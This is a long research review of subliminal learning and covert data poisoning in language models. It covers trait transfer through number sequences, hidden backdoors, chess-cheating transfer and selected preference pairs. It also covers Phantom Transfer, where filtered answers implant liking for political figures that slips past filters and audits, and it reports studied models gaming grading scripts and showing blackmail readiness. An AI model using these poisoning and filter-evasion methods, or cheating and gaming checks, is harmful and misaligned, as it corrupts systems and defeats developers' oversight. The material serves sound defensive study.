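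The theorem's assumptions are strong, and its guarantee covers only one tiny step, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands. It guarantees the direction of the student's movement but not the distance, so a student can move toward its teacher and still name the dolphin. If *Jδ* is zero, the student does not move at all. The theorem also compares two sets of weights, but in the owl experiment, a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt. The proof therefore applies most directly to fine-tuned teachers, which Cloud and colleagues also used.

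The teacher and student do not always need the same starting weights, either. Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect with small classifiers of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any digit images or on the teacher's outputs for the ten classes. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup and found that the student still learned with randomly initialised hidden layers, and even with a different architecture from the teacher's. They conclude that only the final layers, which turn internal activity into outputs, have to be compatible.

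### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers affects the word "owl". Zur and colleagues offer an explanation based on the output layer. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens using an internal vector with only a few thousand dimensions. Tokens therefore have to share directions, so raising the score of one also raises the scores of some unrelated ones. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled, and in Qwen2.5-7B they paired "owl" with "087". They propose that the owl instruction makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often, and that when the student learns to do the same, "owl" also becomes more probable.

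Zur and colleagues tested this link between numbers and animals without any training, by telling the model that it loved a number. With 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers. With 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals, including several that had also responded to training on numbers. Entangled numbers are rare in the teacher's output, so blocking improbable tokens should weaken the transfer. When the researchers stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, GPT-4.1 nano's owl rate fell from 60% to about 28%, which leaves much of the effect unexplained.

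*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of a "link" between an animal and a number. The two may rise and fall together in the model's answers, or have similar output vectors, but neither proves that an internal state tied to the number controls the answer. Comparisons can also mislead when a model splits a number into several tokens. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the link vanished once the analysis compared only numbers of equal length. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that entanglement is a cause of the effect in the number experiment, but not the main one.

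In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens in the training data transfer the preference. Suppose an owl-loving teacher writes 285, 574, 384, and a cat-loving teacher, given the same preceding text, would have written 391 instead of 384. Schrodi and colleagues call the token where the two teachers differ a divergence token. Such tokens make up about 5–18% of the total. The preference still transferred when the student's loss was computed only on divergence tokens, but little or none of it transferred when the loss was computed only on the others.

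Schrodi and colleagues also removed the entangled numbers from the data, and the student still acquired the preference, which conflicts with the claim that those numbers carry the signal. They found that rewording the number requests mostly suppressed the effect, as did mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference. Training a single early layer of the student was enough to produce the effect.

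Knowing which tokens matter does not explain how they change the student's favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. They computed one vector for the teacher's instruction and one for the student's training, averaging over prompts *x*:

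$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

Here *h* is the untrained model's activations and *s* is the system prompt. During training, the student's shift became more closely aligned with the teacher's vector. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

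Interventions provide stronger evidence than the similarity alone. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the teacher's vector as the teacher wrote the numbers but kept the instruction, the data lost nearly all its effect. When they removed the instruction and added only the vector, the numbers still transmitted the preference. Undoing the shift along the finished student's own vector removed more than half of the trait.

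On this account, data that never mentions owls can carry a preference for them because the same vector that makes the model talk about owls also shifts its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the mentions of owls, but a student that learns to reproduce the shifts acquires the whole vector, including the part that concerns owls. This would also explain why the preference fails to transfer between different models, because a vector from one model does little to predict another's numbers. Vectors from the open model OLMo even made Qwen's numbers less predictable. If the account is right, the traits that transfer should be those whose vectors can steer the untrained model. This tended to hold across 16 animals in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not steer the model, and students did not pick up those preferences.

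The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, because the first concerns where the signal is and the second concerns how the student absorbs it. Blank and colleagues are more skeptical of entanglement. If training only made "cat" a more likely word, the student should sometimes answer "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal, but it never does.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the steering account. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted ones. Only the students of steered teachers imitated a steering vector, which contradicts Blank and colleagues on the standard owl experiment. Different models may explain part of the disagreement, since Hadley and Gultepe report results for Gemma and Llama, while Blank and colleagues' clearest results come from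 Qwen. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer grew by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama.

Researchers also disagree about why transfer fails. Blank and colleagues attribute failure to traits that the model represents too weakly to steer it. However, SALVE recovered the animal from datasets that had barely changed their students, so the signal was in the data and the students had failed to absorb it. Two Llama models that showed almost no effect under the usual recipe acquired preferences when the experimenters added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Rank, optimiser and the amount of data also affect transfer. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. The steering vector account has the best causal evidence of the three, at least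 for simple preferences in Qwen, but Blank and colleagues themselves say that it does not explain everything.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating at chess

A favourite animal is easy to transmit, since one sentence in a system prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits, including two skills at which their best students outperformed the base model under every system prompt they tried. Their hardest test used a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. No text on the internet describes this function, so the teacher had to learn it from scratch, which took 50,000 examples. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday requests, and the experimenters removed all digits and all words related to the task.

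*Beyond Owls* trained many of its students by logit distillation, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position rather than the text alone. These probabilities show how likely the teacher was to write something else.

| Trait | Student learned from | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (R²) | Probabilities | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear formula |
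| Predicting the random network (R²) | Text | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.27 for a linear formula |
| Counting letters | Text | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a control student |
| Answering in French after a female name | Probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Probabilities | 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% for control students |

R² is the share of the variation in the right answers that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. The student that learned from probabilities beat the best linear formula, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behavior. The student that saw only text learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the untrained model did in 0.1% of cases, but those numbers did not predict the right answers.

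The letter-counting result is the most relevant to poisoned datasets, because people who publish datasets normally supply text without probabilities. The base model counted correctly 27.3% of the time, about the same as the control student. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8% when it and the teacher both used LoRA only on the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. Nemotron, a model from another family, did about as well as its control after training on the same kind of data (9.5% against 9.3%), but it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

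In the backdoor test, the teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Its students trained on number sequences with no names and no French, filtered to keep only the half most typical of the teacher. When prompted with female names the teacher had trained on, the three students answered in French between 15.0% and 38.8% of the time. With female names the teacher had never trained on, they did so 20.2% of the time on average. No student answered in French after a male name, so the students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. Training on text alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the end of training.

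The chess test used an environment in which a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Dubiński and colleagues steered the teacher until it tried to cheat in every game, then trained students on its number sequences. Those students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the base model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Control students learned from the unsteered model or from models steered with random vectors of the same strength, which makes it unlikely that the numbers had simply damaged the students' good behaviour. Each rate comes from 64 games per student, so the figures are rough.

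These experiments also test the steering account. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student, with an R² of 0.39. When they added 0.5 to every input, which gave values between those seen in training, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. In letter counting, on texts where the answer was higher than any in the teacher's training data, the attention-only student got 11.1% right and the vector got none right. One vector in one layer therefore cannot reproduce everything these students learned. This limits how far Blank and colleagues' explanation applies but doesn't refute it, because their claim mostly concerns prompted teachers and simple preferences.

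### Choosing pairs instead of writing them

All the data so far came from a teacher with the trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that selecting examples from an existing dataset can also implant a trait. They used preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer, *r*⁺, and a rejected one, *r*⁻.

Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, called the reference, and rewards it for raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, writes the loss for one pair as

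$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h(r^+)-h(r^-)\right]\right),\qquad h(r)=\log\frac{\pi(r\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid p)}$$

where π is the model's probability, *p* the prompt, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. At the start both *h* values are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. With β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55.

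Logit-linear selection, the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, describes the desired trait in a system prompt *s* and asks how much that prompt would strengthen a teacher model's preference for the answer already marked as better:

$$w=M_{\text{with } s}-M_{\text{without } s},\qquad M=\log\frac{\pi(r^+)}{\pi(r^-)}$$

where π is now the probability that the teacher gives an answer to the prompt *p*. The margin *M* is the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the rejected one, and the method computes it once with the system prompt and once without.

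Here are two invented pairs, with the teacher's log-probabilities:

| | *r*⁺ with *s* | *r*⁻ with *s* | *r*⁺ without *s* | *r*⁻ without *s* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −40.0 | −43.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Pair B | −30.0 | −35.0 | −29.5 | −35.5 | 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0 |

The teacher prefers the better answer more strongly in pair B, but the trait prompt weakens that preference, so the method drops B and keeps A. The method does not edit the answers. In practice, it divides the score by the length of the answers and keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the dataset.

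A single pair like A has almost no effect. The method relies on the observation that a language model's log-probability for an answer is close to a product of two vectors with about 10,000 dimensions each, one that depends on the system prompt and one that depends on the question and answer. Every pair therefore leans slightly toward or away from any given trait, whatever its topic. Over thousands of selected pairs these small effects add up, while the pairs' unrelated effects largely cancel, as in any fine-tuning on a consistent preference. Shetty also presents a theorem that a student trained on the selected pairs shifts its preferences among them in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. The theorem's assumptions include this product form and a teacher close to the reference model.

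Aden-Ali and colleagues applied this to Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants, with a version of OLMo as the teacher. They removed examples directly related to the trait. Students trained on the remaining data brought up a chosen animal, answered in a language absent from the data or adopted the persona of a despot, depending on the prompt used to select the data. In one example from Shetty's talk, advice on household budgets included a warning about an elephant in the bushes. The researchers measured the animal preference by counting mentions in answers to ten general-knowledge prompts, so their expression rate is close to what other studies would count as leakage. A student that mentions elephants in financial advice is easier to detect than one that names the elephant only when asked.

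Unlike the owl numbers, the selected pairs work across model families. SALVE replicated this with a small OLMo model, which scored 740,000 Tulu pairs and kept 25,000. Pairs were chosen for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and separately for malice. SALVE then trained the small OLMo and four other models on them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The control models were trained the same way on 25,000 random pairs from the same pool. The selected pairs increased the intended trait relative to both the control and the same model before fine-tuning, even in models unrelated to the teacher.

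In their lecture notes on the method, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) trace this to the vectors for questions and answers, which they assume are roughly the same in all models. The same theory is meant to explain the owl numbers, since a teacher with an owl prompt tends to write sequences that lean toward owls. But if models shared those vectors, the numbers should also work on other models, and they mostly don't. Perhaps models represent ordinary sentences similarly but arbitrary strings of digits differently.

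The dataset also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced the result on Tulu 2.5 but not on another preference dataset, despite training 24 students under various settings. In a gentler training regime, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made students no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. Because the method can only select existing pairs, it needs a dataset with enough pairs that lean toward the target trait.

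### A judge that loves cats

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, so someone could also bias the judge without changing the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, with a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. They scored each sequence by how much more probability the judge assigned it with the animal prompt than with a neutral one. The highest-scoring sequence became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. This is logit-linear selection again, applied to new sequences from an unbiased model.

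They trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student learned from pairs that a neutral judge had ranked. The table shows the share of 50 multiple-choice questions on which each student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control student did, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Target | Supervised fine-tuning, normal labels | Supervised fine-tuning, swapped labels | DPO, normal labels | DPO, swapped labels |
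|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 66% | 28% | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 98% | 22% | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 72% | 18% | 44% | 28% |

The control is imperfect because its judge preferred the sequences to which an unbiased model assigns the highest probability, so training on those choices also changed the control student's behavior. Comparing the normal and swapped students directly avoids this problem, since they trained on the same pairs with opposite labels. After DPO, the normal student gave the target a higher probability than the swapped student did on 82% of questions about cats, 96% about lions and 52% about pandas. This suggests that the labels themselves carried a preference for cats and lions, but that DPO passed on almost none for pandas. A second round of judging and training widened the gap between the normal and swapped students under supervised fine-tuning and narrowed it under DPO.

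For each example, the judge picks a best and a worst from five sequences. There are 20 ways to do this, which amounts to about 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as a single bit per example, which is true only of the label once the pair has been chosen.

A typical automated judge reads two answers and states which it prefers, but the experimenters read their judge's internal probabilities instead. When they used only the judge's stated choice between two sequences, the results were erratic. The normal student beat the swapped one on 0% of cat questions, 12% of lion questions and 34% of panda questions, the opposite of what the judge's preference should have produced. A judge that had acquired its preference through training did better on lions and pandas. With that judge, the normal student won on 84% of lion questions and 62% of panda questions when the judge also had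 the animal prompt, and on 58% and 70% when it didn't. On cat questions, it won only 2% with the prompt and 0% without.

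## Liking for a country, a religion or a politician carried by filtered answers

A preference hidden in number sequences rarely passes from one model family to another, and few companies train an assistant on lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues wanted a poisoned dataset that a company might use, so they had a teacher model write new answers to the 52,000 prompts in the Alpaca dataset, ostensibly to teach a student model to be brief. The answers are unremarkable. For example, one teacher answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

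The teacher was also instructed to write with warmth toward one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Two filters then removed answers that gave the target away. The first used about 100 text patterns for each target. The second was GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which received an explanation of the attack and examples of how the sentiment might show. It rated every answer three times, and any rating above zero excluded the answer. Draganov and colleagues call the method Phantom Transfer.

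The control students trained on answers that the same teacher wrote without being told to favour anything. They named the target as their favourite close to 0% of the time, so training on curt answers does not produce the liking by itself. The filters ran only on the poisoned corpora, but this difference from the control data probably weakens the effect.

### Which students acquired the liking

The teachers were GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. Both were also students, along with GPT-4.1 mini and the open model OLMo-2-13B. Draganov and colleagues trained the open students for two passes over the data using LoRA at rank 8, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They trained the OpenAI students through the company's fine-tuning service.

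Nearly every combination implanted the intended preference. GPT-4.1, trained on a random 90% of each Gemma-3 corpus, named Reagan in 80% of its answers about favourites, Catholicism in 64%, the UK in 50% and Stalin in 33%. The clear failure was the pro-Stalin corpus that GPT-4.1 wrote as a teacher. Draganov and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently well-behaved model won't play an admirer of Stalin, even when instructed to.

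They also trained three further students on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B. All the matching control students scored 0%.

| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The students' susceptibility varied with the preference. Qwen3 took up the preference for Reagan almost completely and the one for Catholicism hardly at all, while Gemma-4 did the reverse on a smaller scale. Being closely related to the teacher didn't help either, since Gemma-4 is the closest relative of Gemma-3 in the table and has the lowest rate for Reagan, at 6%. That rate is uncertain because it represents only three of the test's 50 answers. If the poisoned and control students were equally likely to name Reagan, three such answers would all come from the poisoned student about one time in eight.

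Students sometimes develop a preference for something related to the target instead. An earlier post by the same team, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, describes students trained on pro-Stalin data that developed a preference for Lenin, and students trained on pro-UK data that shifted toward Ireland. When the team added the language-model filter to the pattern filter, students trained on the Catholic corpus shifted toward Eastern Orthodoxy. The team concludes that heavier filtering reduces the attack's precision more than its strength.

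For this reason Draganov and colleagues report a second, broader score that also accepts three related answers, such as "Christianity" for Catholicism. The broader score is sometimes lower than the first, once by 16 points. This would be impossible if both scores used the same set of answers, so they presumably sampled the two separately. The gap gives a rough idea of how much any single figure in this experiment can vary.

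### What makes the liking stronger

A teacher can answer "tell me a story" in many more ways than an arithmetic problem, which has only one sensible answer. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini score the Alpaca prompts for open-endedness, then built corpora of 5,000 pro-Catholic answers to prompts from the top and the middle of the ranking. Gemma-3 students named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on the most open-ended prompts, and less than 20% after training on those from the middle.

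Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts worked much better when mixed with poisoned answers to narrow prompts than when mixed with clean answers. The narrow answers may carry a little of the preference, or the clean answers may pull the student back toward neutral wording. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

A larger test covered 30 public figures, including scientists, athletes, activists and world leaders. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 10,000 answers for each, and Gemma-3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters trained on the same corpora with the same settings. The target's rate rose for a large portion of the figures at every model size, and for more of them in the largest model. Draganov and colleagues also asked the students, before fine-tuning, to choose the more admirable figure in every possible pair. Figures that a student already favored tended to gain more, though this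 pattern was loose and became noisy in the largest model. The test compared each student with its base model, not with a student trained on clean answers, so part of each change may come from fine-tuning itself.

An attacker therefore can't predict the result for a given target. The 30 corpora came from one recipe, and their effects ranged widely.

### Count or fraction

Draganov and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which are 40% poison. They conclude that the strength of the attack depends on the fraction of poisoned answers, not their number.

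This appears to contradict a well-known result from Souly and colleagues (2025). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained models of several sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, so the stage of training can't explain the disagreement.

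The two experiments measure different things. In the pretraining experiment, the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger string. Clean text never contains that string, so adding more of it doesn't train the model to respond differently when the string appears. The liking for Catholicism has no trigger and has to show in ordinary answers to ordinary requests, so every clean answer to such a request trains the model against it.

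A small calculation makes the difference concrete. Suppose a teacher uses some turn of phrase in a share *q*₁ of its answers when it has the preference and *q*₀ when it doesn't. A student that fits a corpus with poison fraction *f* will learn to use the phrase at the rate

$$q = f\,q_1 + (1-f)\,q_0$$

With invented values of 6% for *q*₁, 2% for *q*₀ and 0.4 for *f*, the rate is 3.6% whether the corpus holds 5,000 answers or 10,000, because the formula does not include corpus size. If every poisoned example contains a trigger that no clean example contains, the student can learn one rate for prompts with the trigger and another for prompts without it. The rate with the trigger is *q*₁ whatever the value of *f*, provided there are enough triggered examples to learn from, which depends on their number rather than their share of the corpus.

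Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found a case where adding clean data strengthened the poison's effect. Their poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading script under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. A student trained on these alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. When poisoned examples made up only 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate under that prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary assistant prompt did not change. Their explanation is that poisoned data alone doesn't show whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the prompt, and that clean examples of the same task teach the student to link it to the prompt. The effect requires a trigger that is absent from the clean data, and the always-on liking has no trigger.

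The evidence for the fraction rule is still thin, because it comes from one target, one student model and two corpus sizes, one twice the other. Feng and colleagues diluted a pro-Reagan corpus and found that the liking weakened with dilution in every student, falling to the level of the untrained model at the smaller fractions. But they kept the set of prompts fixed and swapped poisoned answers for clean ones, so the number of poisoned answers fell along with the fraction.

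If the rule holds, a liking spread invisibly across recipes and grammar exercises needs a large share of the corpus. An attacker could install it by supplying the whole dataset, but not by slipping a few hundred examples into a company's data. Yan and colleagues used just 52 examples out of 52,000 to make a model write negatively about Joe Biden, but those examples were openly negative and concentrated on a subject that the rest of the corpus hardly touched.

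### Filtering one answer at a time

The obvious defence is to search the corpus and delete the poison. Draganov and colleagues tested this with a basic defender, who suspects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target, and an "oracle" defender, who knows both, as no real defender would.

The researchers first checked that their filters worked. On a standard backdoor corpus with an odd trigger word, both a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge caught every poisoned example. The oracle judge also caught every example in two corpora from research on unexpected generalisation, one of which gives a model the persona of Hitler. In a further test, the judge received a codebook and a description of a scheme for hiding a code in harmless-looking answers. It removed all 1,035 coded answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

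The same filters caught almost none of the poisoned answers in Phantom Transfer. The table shows the share that each filter flagged in the corpora that Gemma-3 wrote.

| Filter | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic judge | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Oracle judge | 5.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Basic word frequency | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Oracle word frequency | 5.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

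The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of answers in a clean corpus and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither was distinguishing poisoned text from ordinary text. The word-frequency filter was mostly responding to features such as code formatting.

The oracle judge's low figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.1-mini had already checked every answer while the corpus was being made, using an explanation of the attack, and only answers it passed three times were kept. The oracle judge is the same model with much the same explanation, so it was unlikely to find much.

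Training students on the filtered corpora is a better test. The next table shows how often two students named the target after training on Gemma-3's answers. The baseline is a corpus with a random 10% removed. For the last column, GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer before training.

| Student and target | Random removal | Oracle judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
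| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Averaged over the eight rows, the rate is 58% at baseline, 51% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both defences marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect on average and over two-thirds of it for Reagan in the smaller student. That student still names Reagan a quarter of the time, which is too often for a deployed model.

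Five further defences did little better. Four turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for outliers or clusters. With these defences, GPT-4.1 mini still named its target between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned answers for all four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. It sorted answers into five classes, clean and one for each target, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Deleting every answer it didn't label clean reduced the rate for Stalin to 0%, but left it at 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the UK and 56% for Reagan.

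That 30% helps explain why filtering fails. A single answer contains some evidence of poisoning, but very little. Suppose that 6% of poisoned answers and 4% of clean ones contain a certain word (the figures are invented). Finding the word in an answer raises the odds that it is poisoned by a factor of only 1.5, and if the corpus is an even mixture, a filter that deletes such answers removes two clean ones for every three poisoned ones. In a fully poisoned corpus of 10,000 answers, though, the word would appear about 600 times, compared with about 400, give or take 20, in a clean corpus of the same size. Poisoning can therefore be detectable in the corpus as a whole even when no single answer reveals it. Detecting it this way requires a trustworthy clean corpus for comparison and some idea of which of many thousands of words to count. The oracle word-frequency filter failed even with a clean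 corpus as its reference.

Filtering can also fail when no one has deliberately poisoned the data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its fine-tuning data. Two of them were confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. For each, they found a small set of prompts where dropping the prompts from the data didn't remove the trait, but having a different model answer them did. One of their hypotheses is that very mild versions of a trait escape the filter and grow into obvious ones. Replacing the answers also gives the model examples of how to behave instead, which deletion can't do. This may partly explain why paraphrasing every answer with another model worked better against Phantom Transfer than removing suspicious answers.

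### Are the cues still in the text?

Unlike the owl numbers, some of the answers that got past both filters contain hints a reader could recognise. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* acknowledges that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal" and prints some of the more revealing answers. For the colour of joy, the Catholic teacher chose gold and the British one chose cornflower blue. A pro-UK metaphor for winter was a "grey, tweed cloak", and a Catholic metaphor for homework was a thorny crown. The phrase "forging ahead" appeared often in the pro-Stalin corpus.

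In the comments under that post, a reader tested whether a language model could work out the targets. The reader gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the post with the targets blacked out and the first 1,000 answers of each corpus with the overt examples removed. Claude identified the UK and New York, a fifth target in that early version. It guessed Russia for Stalin and missed Catholicism and Reagan. The team behind the post then reported its own test, in which it told Claude only that a corpus meant to teach brevity might be poisoned. On the three corpora where the reader had some success, Claude identified only Stalin. It described the New York corpus as meant to promote hallucinations. These were single attempts, but a real defender would, as in the second test, have no explanation of the attack.

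According to Feng and colleagues, two critiques, Casademunt and colleagues (2026) and Conmy (2026), attribute the transfer between model families to subtle traces of the target's meaning that survive the filters. Casademunt and colleagues titled their post *Phantom transfer works via extremely subtle semantic cues*. Conmy co-wrote that post, so the two critiques are not fully independent. Draganov and colleagues read their samples and found them benign, but acknowledge that they ran no formal test with human reviewers.

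Feng and colleagues also searched the Catholic corpus for words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found at least one in about one answer in 200. They then had a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, apply the original judging instructions to a sample of the corpus. Gemini rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained a listed word and 2% of the others. The original judge had accepted these rejected answers.

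They had the same teacher write a new corpus and used Gemini as the filter. Gemma-3-4B students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often as students trained on the original corpus when both used LoRA at rank 1, and the gap was wider at rank 256. By the rates above, Gemini would reject only a little over 2% of the original corpus. If the new corpus resembled the old one, a small and fairly readable part of the data caused about half of the effect. The result comes from one training seed, and the two corpora differ in more than the filter because the teacher wrote the second from scratch.

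Draganov and colleagues found that much of the liking survived paraphrasing. A simple version of this view doesn't easily explain that, because paraphrasing should have disturbed any cue that depends on exact wording. Cues that depend on meaning could survive, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. In one of their examples, "Oh, love, how dreadful" became "Oh, dear, that's awful", which sounds almost as British.

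Draganov and colleagues also built a steering vector for each sentiment from the activations of Gemma-3-4B, and generated 10,000 answers with the vector in place of the instruction. They left these answers unfiltered, and some openly expressed the sentiment. Yet students of the filtered, instruction-based corpora acquired the liking more strongly, while those of the steered corpora mostly stayed below 20% even on the broader score. Draganov and colleagues call the finding confusing. If visible cues were all that mattered, the steered data should have had the stronger effect. One possible reason is that the steered teacher was smaller than the 12-billion-parameter model behind the main corpora, and a vector averaged over 500 prompts may produce cruder text than an instruction does.

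The October 2026 revision of their paper is much closer to the critics' position. It proposes that models learn common associations during pretraining between each target and subtle patterns of wording and framing, and that these associations let the signal pass between model families. That would fit the stronger effect of open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more choice of wording and framing. The revision does not establish which features carry the signal.

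The remaining disagreement is mostly about how readable the cues are. Transfer between model families is good evidence that the cues involve shared meaning, because patterns peculiar to one model, like those in the owl numbers, mostly fail to transfer. Gemini's success suggests that a better judge can find a useful part of them. But about half the effect remained after Gemini's filtering, and the faintest cues may be too weak for any judge that reads one answer at a time. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a method called GradDiff on the poisoned and clean Phantom Transfer corpora. They report that it identifies the poisoned trait without being told what it is, which no filter in the original study was designed to do.

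### Questioning the finished model

Draganov and colleagues also audited the students after training, and the simplest method, asking direct questions, worked best. They asked students with the liking for Reagan questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off in the replies. GPT-5 flagged the replies as suspicious in 100% of these evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3.

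With a false-alarm rate of 30%, one such verdict is weak evidence that a model is poisoned. If one model in 100 were poisoned, a model that raised suspicion would have only about a 3% chance of being the poisoned one, because the 99 clean models would produce some 30 false alarms. Repeating the evaluation and comparing the rate with that of a clean model is more informative, and here the gap between 100% and 30% is wide. The judge also had an easier task than most auditors face, because a question about favourites directly tests the kind of behaviour that the corpus had altered, and the judge only had to notice that something was off, without naming Reagan as the target.

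Pre-fill audits, in which the auditor writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue, gave mixed results. They need open weights or similar access, so they could not be used on the GPT-4.1 students. Petri barely distinguished the poisoned students from the control, with either its default instructions or custom ones. This might be expected, since Petri was built to look for harmful conduct.

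Draganov and colleagues also built a version in which the liking appears only in certain contexts. It survived the data filters and was harder to detect with the model audits.

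## Whether LoRA makes hidden preferences easier to implant

Most of the open models in these experiments acquired their preferences through LoRA, often at rank 8. If LoRA is what allows the preference to be implanted, a company could protect itself by paying for full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact. Five months later, Feng and colleagues traced part of that result to the learning rate. Both teams found that full fine-tuning on a small set of number sequences passes on almost nothing, but Feng and colleagues found that a large enough set does pass on the preference.

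### One learning rate for every rank

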